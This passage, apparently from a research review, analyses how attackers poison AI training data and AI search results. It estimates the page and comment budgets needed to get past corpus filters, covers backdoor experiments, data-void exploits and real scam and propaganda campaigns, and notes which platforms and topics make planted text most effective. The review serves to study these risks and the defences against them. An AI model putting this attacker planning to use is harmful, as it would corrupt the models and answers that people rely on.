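| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The last three stages together let through 5.5% of pages. About 0.13% of pages get through all the stages, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. At 0.13%, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the corpus.

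Most of those attempts would take almost no effort, because 96.6% of the pages have no comments and a program could skip them. On pages that do have comments, about 4% of planted comments survive, so an attacker would have to post about 6,300 comments for 250 to survive.

The true number is higher for several reasons. Only about 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account, and some sites block automated posts in ways that a stored copy of the page doesn't show. The sample contains only pages that Common Crawl had already collected, so the estimate doesn't account for the chance that a crawler returns after the attacker posts. The estimate is also based on a single set of filters, which may differ from those of commercial developers.

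A larger problem is that a short comment is a poor substitute for one of the 250 documents Souly and colleagues planted, which averaged 1,680 tokens. If the attack's success depends on the total number of poisoned tokens, matching theirs would take about 8,400 comments of 50 tokens each. The table applies the same survival rates to those 8,400 comments and to the larger budgets from earlier experiments.

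| Goal | Items needed in the corpus | Pages to try | Comments to post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish backdoor, if each comment counts as a document | 250 | 190,000 | 6,300 |
| Gibberish backdoor, if the tokens must match | 8,400 | 6.2 million | 210,000 |
| Ten-point shift towards one company, before instruction tuning | 5,000–10,000 | 3.7–7.4 million | 130,000–250,000 |
| Agent backdoor | 500,000 | 370 million | 13 million |

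The last row is an underestimate if length matters, because the agent documents were about four times as long as a comment. Graf and colleagues consider the attack in the first row feasible with automated posting. The attacks in the other rows would be much harder to carry out unnoticed.

Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but they failed as a route. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. Most slots were empty because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't do. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, about three quarters of the slots held content in a sealed frame that text extraction can't read, and the few with readable text contained nothing an advertiser had written. Since p is essentially zero, buying more advertisements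 wouldn't help.

### What filters do to the budget

A filter that removes a share c of the poison multiplies the number of pages needed by 1/(1 − c), so catching 90% means an attacker needs 10 times as many pages, and catching 99% means 100 times as many. Adding a 99% filter to the existing ones would raise the first row of the table to 19 million pages and 630,000 comments. This is the best reason to doubt that a requirement of 250 documents makes pretraining easy to attack.

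A filter can catch 99% of the poison only if it can tell poison from ordinary text, and current filters mostly look for pages that are short, repetitive or badly written. Pages with planted comments passed the filters 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the same kind of page with its original comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. They also had GPT-4.1 rewrite planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones survived, but survival didn't significantly improve. The filters judge whole pages, so whether a comment survives probably depends more on the page around it than on its wording.

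*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested filters on text that people had published to corrupt AI training. The filters for FineWeb, another open pretraining corpus, kept 27 of 158 such documents (17%), compared with 33% of ordinary crawled pages that had passed the language check. The difference was mainly due to the documents' format, and the filters showed no sign of picking out the corrupted ones. Of the 27 documents kept, 23 (85%) had real defects, compared with 70% before filtering, though the sample is too small to show that the share rose. One common set of rules accepted poisoned documents from two published attacks more often than the clean versions, because the poison made short documents longer or replaced brief refusals with fluent answers.

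Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed the filters, using GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph. The planted gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, so an attacker would need to plant more than 80 times as many pages. A trigger attached to harmful requests survived in 6.7%. Plain claims that one company was better than another survived in 65%, which requires about 1.5 times as many pages.

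Rewriting is therefore close to a 99% filter against the gibberish backdoor, the attack that needed the fewest documents of those measured. It does little against ordinary-looking falsehoods, but these need more documents and mostly faded during instruction tuning in the company experiments. Developers could also strip out comments, or distrust text that appeared on a page between two crawls. Graf and colleagues suggest both but tested neither, and removing comments would discard a lot of genuine writing.

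### Live tests on search tools

A page planted for a search tool has an effect only if the tool indexes it and then selects it for an answer. Two studies from October 2026 measured how often this happens with real products.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, studied data voids, which are subjects with little or no reliable material online. They invented 56 harmless claims and published one web page for each. They asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which produced 504 answers. They counted an answer as a success if it cited the page, used its content without a citation or listed the page as a source.

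| Where the page appeared | Pages | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website more than six years old | 20 | 78% | 38% | 52% | 56% |
| New website, submitted to Google by hand | 21 | 14% | 43% | 30% | 29% |
| New website, left for search engines to find | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Overall, 31% of answers drew on the planted page, or 42.3% excluding the third group. Google indexed the first two groups within 48 hours, and AI companies' crawlers reached the older website after ten days. The researchers collected the answers on day 25, once each tool's results had become fairly stable from day to day.

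These rates aren't comparable with the attack success rates for retrieval stores, because an answer can cite a page and still cast doubt on it. But of the 149 answers that cited or used a planted page, 73.2% gave no warning. A sceptical question made a warning more likely but didn't reliably keep the page out of the answer.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested ten search tools, six of them Chinese. They posted 27 articles on three topics to nine publishing platforms that the tools already cited often. Within seven days, eight tools cited the posts about an invented engineering concept. Only three cited the posts on whether AI will replace junior programmers, and only three cited those about an invented keyboard. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, described this as a success for the concept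 and mostly a failure for the other topics.

That summary is fair to the first experiment but makes the method look less reliable than it was. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including a bookstore, a toy and a television show, using only three posts for each. Nine of the ten gained at least one citation within a week. The tools seem to have misread the name of the tenth. Across 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a planted post and 28.8% repeated one of its invented details.

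Where the text appears matters more than how much of it there is. Liu and colleagues compared matched articles on platforms that the tools cited often and platforms they rarely or never cited. The often-cited platform produced the first citation for all five topics. The best of the other platforms needed 20 posts to be cited, and a self-hosted website had no citations after 40 posts and a week. In a separate test on one popular platform, 20 posts on one topic received about five times as many citations as a single post on another.

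The n/p calculation therefore works less well for search. Going by the results of Guerra and colleagues, an attacker might expect to need about two pages per successful answer on an established website and three or four on a new one. But extra pages on one topic tend to succeed or fail together. After accounting for hosting, tone, tool and the other factors they varied, the researchers attributed about 37% of the remaining variation to differences between the invented claims. On a website that search engines haven't found, p is zero, so adding pages doesn't help.

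### Why thinly covered topics are easiest

A page planted in a data void has almost no genuine texts to outrank. In the retrieval experiments, adding accurate texts on the same question cut one attack's success from 62% to 11%. An invented topic has few or no such texts, and the model has no knowledge from training that could contradict the page.

A language model's choice of sources also seems to depend on the competition. Smirnov (2026), in *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview*, trained a small model to rewrite search snippets so that a language model would pick them. Training failed when the rewriter saw only its own snippet and worked once it could see the competing ones. Smirnov concludes that a snippet wins by being better than its rivals, not by meeting a fixed standard. If so, even a weak page could win when it has no rivals.

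The evidence from live tests is less clear than the theory. The keyboard was as new to the web as the engineering concept, yet far fewer tools cited it. The questions about it asked for comparisons and purchase advice, so pages about real keyboards may have competed with the planted ones. Liu and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of novelty from the effects of the subject and the kind of question. Guerra and colleagues tested only data voids, so their study can't show how much harder a well-covered topic would be to target.

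The opinion topic is the closest either study comes to a crowded subject. Once a tool had cited a post on it, 18.8% of that tool's answers from then on cited one, and 3.5% repeated a planted detail. For the invented concept, the figures were 62.9% and 32.2%. A single new page claiming that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile would face far more competition than any of these posts.

Hardly anyone asks about data voids, which is a drawback for the attacker. Guerra and colleagues assumed that someone had already heard the invented term, perhaps in an online forum, and looked it up. The attacker has to arrange that as well. Breaking news is the main exception, because many people search before reliable accounts exist. Claims attached to a recent event had about 3.6 times the average odds of success, the highest of the five kinds of void in the study.

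### Delay and feedback

An attacker who targets search can see the result within days. Each tool that cited the posts by Liu and colleagues did so for the first time between one day and more than five days after publication. The researchers also paid a marketing company $14 to promote an invented research topic. The company published 13 posts within half an hour, and ByteDance's chatbot Doubao cited one of them within the next hour. This shows how quickly an attacker might learn whether a page works, though one purchase can't establish a success rate. An attacker whose page isn't cited can revise it and try again, which at a week per attempt allows about 50 attempts a year.

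An attacker who plants text for pretraining gets no such confirmation. A crawler has to collect the page, and the developer has to filter the corpus, pretrain a model, post-train it and release it, which takes months. The attacker could then question the model, but a normal answer wouldn't show whether the filters had dropped the pages, too few pages had got through, or post-training had removed the effect. Graf and colleagues call the attacker's influence "indirect and probabilistic". Open corpora are a partial exception because their makers publish the data sources and filtering tools. An attacker could run text through the filters before posting it and search the released corpus afterwards.

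Search results can also outlast the page. When Liu and colleagues deleted their posts after 11 days, citations fell, but Doubao was still citing the invented concept when the test ended four days later, probably from stored copies. A training snapshot keeps planted text much longer. Carlini and colleagues note that a malicious Wikipedia edit stays in the snapshot after moderators revert it, so it can reach every model later trained on that copy.

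## Where attackers are likely to put their effort

Planting text for search tools gives an attacker quick results, while planting it for pretraining has the advantage that training snapshots last a long time. The choice probably also depends on who can get text in, whether the attacker can see the result, how many questions and products the poison reaches, and how easily someone can find and remove it.

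| | Retrieval, including web search | Fine-tuning set | Pretraining corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Anyone with a page the tool will index | Staff, contractors and data suppliers | Anyone whose page a crawler collects and the filters keep |
| Delay | Hours to weeks | Until the next fine-tuned version | Months or longer |
| Feedback | Ask the tool and read the answer | Possible for an insider | Almost none |
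| Breadth | One subject, in every tool that finds the page | One model and its descendants | Every model trained on the corpus |
| Durability | Until someone removes the page or better pages outrank it | Until later training corrects it | As long as developers reuse the snapshot, unless later training corrects the model |
| Finding and removing it | Easy to see in answers, though copies survive | The developer can trace the supplier | Hard to find, and deleting the page doesn't fix the model |

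Feedback matters so much because it lets an attacker try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give an 88% chance that at least one works. An attacker with one attempt and no view of the result would need a method that works 88% of the time to do as well. The live tests of search tools suggest that attempts on the same subject tend to succeed or fail together, which would make the real advantage smaller. An attacker can reduce this problem by changing the subject or the website.

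### One page, one day

In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain showed how little effort a search attack can take. He published a page on his personal website ranking himself first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, and cited an invented championship as evidence. Within 24 hours, he told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that the page took 20 minutes to write and that only Anthropic's Claude was not fooled.

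Futurism explained that Germain's page worked because the tools search the web for answers their training data lacks. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* noted that Google's data show almost no searches on the subject, so the page had no competition. The page also had no natural audience, which is the usual drawback of a data void.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried and failed to take the title with a page about a later contest. Germain thinks his claim had more support by then, because his BBC article repeated it to debunk it and several blogs had picked it up. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that when nobody else has written about a subject, later planted pages have to compete with the first one, and that a published correction can help the false claim rank.

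Businesses use the same method to sell things. Germain cited a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind and, in about 44% of cases, drew on a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. He also found AI answers about a medical product that relied on a fake study the company behind it had put online. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) that whether such work counts as poisoning or as a brand campaign depends on your perspective.

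### Fake phone numbers and login pages

Poisoning retrieval suits fraud especially well, because a scammer needs only one wrong answer when someone looks for help. In December 2025, the security company Aurascape described a campaign that led AI assistants to recommend fake airline support numbers. Scammers had planted the numbers on hacked government and university websites, in blogs and Yelp reviews, and under YouTube videos. Graphika, which studies online manipulation, found scammers planting fake support documents on hacked websites. AI features in search engines sometimes listed scam numbers as the place to report fraud, which put some people who had already been defrauded at risk again.

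A larger investigation, Dark Sourcery, followed in September 2026. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz detected attacks targeting 374 brands, mainly airlines, travel platforms and banks. Callers reach a professional-sounding call centre that charges far more than official rates. The scammers publish thousands of posts a day, and AI tools keep using cached copies after a website removes the original.

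Thousands of posts a day across 374 brands averages at least five per brand, far more than the single passage that was enough in laboratory stores. People ask many different questions about each brand, websites delete posts, and search engines never index some of them. The laboratory count is therefore a minimum, and real campaigns make up for the losses by publishing more.

The number of brands targeted doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds. The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI, which closed the report as "not reproducible" because answers vary from one query to the next. Google replied that its vulnerability reward programme doesn't cover misleading AI answers. Neither reply shows how often a customer would receive a fake number.

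Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* measures how common a related scam is. In June 2026, the security company asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity how to reach the login pages of large banks and retailers. Of 2,905 answers, 1.7% (about 49) contained a malicious link, such as a fake login page or shop. The answers held about seven links each, 20,706 in total, and 0.28% of those links were malicious. Even these low rates could expose many people to scams. If a million people a month asked such questions and the same rate held, about 17,000 would get an answer with a malicious link.

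Netcraft attributes the problem to scammers who optimise their pages for AI search. Its data can't establish that because, as the company acknowledges, ordinary phishing pages can also appear in AI answers. Its explanation is supported by a Fudan University study it cites, in which AI search engines blocked 99.78% of traditional search spam, while techniques designed for AI retrieval doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached answers. TechRadar reported that Microsoft has also found attackers getting AI tools to recommend malicious websites. The addresses Netcraft found in 2026 belonged to working scams, whereas a year earlier its main worry was addresses that chatbots invented and nobody owned.

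### What training offers that search cannot

The best argument for poisoning pretraining data is that a larger corpus is harder to check, but a simple backdoor needs about the same number of poisoned documents. If documents average 1,000 tokens, a corpus of 260 billion tokens holds 260 million documents, and 250 poisoned ones make up about one in a million. Someone who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one. In a corpus 50 times larger, the chance would be about 0.02%. Automated filters can check every document, but they mostly miss fluent falsehoods.

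Poisoned training data also affects systems that never search for documents, such as a model on a phone or inside a company's closed network. Several developers may train on the same public archive, so one planted document could affect models from all of them. Deleting the original page doesn't change models already trained on it.

Poisoning training data becomes attractive to attackers mainly when search tools remove planted pages quickly. Suppose, to use invented figures, that people ask a question 1,000 times a day. A planted page that changes 60% of the answers for two weeks produces 8,400 false ones. A model that learned the falsehood and repeats it 10% of the time for a year produces 36,500. But if the training attack has only a one-in-ten chance of getting through the filters and post-training, its expected total falls to 3,650, and those answers begin months later.

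Training data is a less appealing target in practice for two reasons. First, the small, steady count of poisoned documents applies only to simple backdoors, so the break-even point doesn't apply to false answers, which are still easier to produce by poisoning a retrieval store. Second, most backdoors need someone to put the trigger in the model's input. An attacker who can do that can usually add other text too, and might get the same result with a planted passage. A backdoor is worth the extra effort if it works more reliably than the passage or gets past defences that would catch the passage. It is also worth more when ordinary users supply the trigger themselves, as in the agent experiments with the ordinary-text trigger.

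The poison may not last either, since further clean training can weaken it. Vasilios Mavroudis, who worked on the 250-document study, told Fortune (2025) that companies should treat data as manufacturers treat supplies, checking sources and testing the finished model for bad behaviour. Fortune also reported that a model that has become less helpful is harder to spot than one that no longer responds. That helps a saboteur who wants to avoid notice, but making a model less helpful takes far more text than planting a backdoor.

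### Activists who want to poison crawlers

Some people attack training data because they oppose AI. Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, gives website owners links to hide in their pages, which lead AI crawlers to code with deliberate errors. Its stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). An unnamed source told The Register that its members work for major US AI companies. By August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* had described a wider movement that includes people who want to flood the web with misleading text.

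Poisoning is still a small part of what AI's opponents do. *Anti-AI in the Wild* identified 3,312 actions against AI among posts from 25 Reddit communities, and 4.6% of them involved data poisoning. Altering images so that models can't learn from them properly was much more common. The researchers also traced text from three web addresses that Reddit users had disclosed, and found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl and one page in FineWeb. The FineWeb page came from a tarpit, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages.

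Comparing the activists' 564 documents with the 250 that taught models a backdoor is misleading, because the 250 all taught the same response to the same trigger, whereas the activists' documents contain many unrelated errors. The activists' stated aim is general damage, which depends mostly on the poison's share of the corpus. If each document held 1,000 tokens, all 564 would make up about 0.00006% of a trillion-token corpus. The researchers traced only three addresses, so the true number of documents is probably higher, but it would have to be a million, about 1,800 times higher, to reach 0.1%.

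Poison Fountain's code might be more effective if it repeated the same few errors, since repetition could train a model to make them. Filters would be unlikely to stop it. A public set of code filters kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's documents and 95.0% of real code, although 66.5% of the poisoned documents contained fabricated facts, misused functions or broken logic. Nobody has shown that these documents changed a deployed model.

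The activists' one visible success came through search. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI answers stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies caught from his vice-president. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, traced the answer partly to a Reddit group that invents such stories to mislead AI models, and partly to the tool's errors in combining sources. The system almost certainly fetched the posts when users asked, although AdNews later wrote that the language model had absorbed them, which suggests training. The posts gave June 7 as the date of death, and the false answer was in the news by June 25, which is too little time for anyone to collect the posts, pretrain a model on them and release it.

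A false event can create a data void even within a heavily covered subject. Many pages discuss Trump, yet few genuine ones would have addressed his death from rabies on a particular day, because it didn't happen.

The answer had been corrected by August, when AdNews reported that the group had 46,000 followers. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its posts are clearly satire, and that Reddit's systems block 23 million views of spam a day. A human reader would probably recognise the posts as jokes, but an AI summary can keep the claim and drop the absurd details that make the joke obvious.

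### Fine-tuning as an insider's route

Poisoning a fine-tuning set suits employees, annotators, contractors and data suppliers, who can add examples to it. The number of poisoned examples needed is a minor obstacle for them, since an annotator could write 100 in the course of ordinary work.

The bigger problem for a contractor who poisons fine-tuning data is getting caught. Someone can publish a web page anonymously, but a contractor's examples usually arrive under a name and a contract. A developer who discovers the planted behaviour can look for whoever supplied the examples behind it. This route probably suits someone with a strong motive or a false identity, or someone who expects to have left before anyone notices. An insider may also learn from the developer's tests whether the attack worked, which an outsider poisoning a pretraining corpus can't do.

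Smaller organisations may be easier targets. According to TechRadar's article on the activists, AI systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies often rely on narrower datasets and weaker security checks than the big commercial chatbots do. But a narrow dataset is small enough to read in full, and attackers lose their advantage wherever someone does.

An attacker can avoid the developer's checks by training a model and publishing it, as in the *SilentCall* experiments. The difficulty then is persuading others to download it. The fraud and activist campaigns above used neither a supplier's access nor a tampered model, so the link between insiders and fine-tuning is inferred from who has access.

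### Propaganda networks

State propaganda doesn't fit neatly into one route. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that mostly republish material from elsewhere, including Russian state media. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 150 sites in March 2025. McKenzie Sadeghi, who led NewsGuard's audit, cites an estimate by the non-profit American Sunlight Project of 182 domains and about 3.6 million articles a year, or nearly 10,000 a day.

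Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. The Decoder reported that one of them had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network's main goal was probably to influence AI models rather than human readers, a tactic now called LLM grooming. Low readership is only indirect evidence of that aim, since an automated network can keep republishing articles whether or not people read them.

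NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated them in 33% of their answers (Meduza, 2025). NewsGuard chose its questions because the network had published on them, so this figure doesn't estimate how often chatbots repeat propaganda in ordinary use.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) conclude instead that chatbots' references to Kremlin disinformation "reflect information gaps, not manipulation" (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, with the appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*). They ran an audit to compare grooming with data voids as explanations. One of NewsGuard's questions, about whether Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, drew no references to the Pravda sites. They describe the audit as preliminary and narrow, so it doesn't rule out grooming on other subjects or in other chatbots.

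If volume shaped the answers, the network's claims should also appear on subjects that reliable sources cover well, whereas if scarcity is the cause, they should appear mainly on subjects almost nobody else has written about. The retrieval experiments support the scarcity explanation, because adding accurate texts on a question sharply reduced the success of planted ones, while adding millions of unrelated texts had little effect.

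Volume still matters even when sources are scarce, because a propagandist can't easily predict which obscure claims people will ask about. Publishing thousands of articles a day is a cheap way to have a page ready for many of them, and a chatbot uses such a page because few other sources cover the claim. Lawfare similarly distinguishes propaganda that reaches AI answers because it has spread widely from deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems.

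Neither audit establishes whether the false claims came from search or from training. NewsGuard wrote that the network was infiltrating the data chatbots retrieve, while The Decoder described grooming as the manipulation of training data. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would help tell the two apart.

The network's volume is large enough to matter for training as well. In the comment study by Graf and colleagues, about 5% to 7% of pages with comments passed the filters. If a crawler collected all 3.6 million articles and they passed at the same rate, between 180,000 and 260,000 would enter a corpus each year. The actual number would be lower, because a crawler wouldn't collect every page and developers remove near-duplicates, which are common among the network's republished articles. The remainder could still exceed the few thousand documents needed to plant false facts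 in the experiments, at least for a story the network repeated often. Post-training and accurate coverage might then weaken the effect, and nobody has measured how much of it remains in a commercial model.

### Which attacker chooses which route

| Attacker | Likely route | What people have observed | What is still inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scammer | Search | Fake support numbers and phishing links in live AI answers | How often customers see or act on the fake support numbers |
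| Company selling a product | Search | ChatGPT citing companies' rankings of themselves | How many sales the answers bring |
| Activist against AI | Crawlers by intention, search in practice | 564 documents in Common Crawl, one page in FineWeb and a false DuckDuckGo answer | Any damage to a trained model |
| Propaganda network | Search and pretraining together | Chatbots repeating its claims and citing its sites | Whether models learned the claims in training |
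| Contractor or data supplier | Fine-tuning | Successful experiments by researchers | Whether real insiders have tried it |
| Patient saboteur, such as an intelligence service | Pretraining, or a tampered model offered for download | Successful experiments by researchers | Whether anyone has tried it on a commercial model |

Most attackers want money or attention soon, so search is the natural choice. Pretraining suits an attacker who can wait a year, wants a lasting effect, and doesn't mind never learning why an attempt failed. Netcraft considers it a realistic possibility that criminals will target training data in the near to medium term, but does not present this as something it has observed.

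Public reports probably overstate how much attackers prefer search, because attacks on search are easier to see. A scammer's phone number has to appear in answers to earn money, so researchers can find it by asking the questions that customers ask. A backdoor has no visible effect until someone supplies the trigger, and its owner has good reason to keep it secret.
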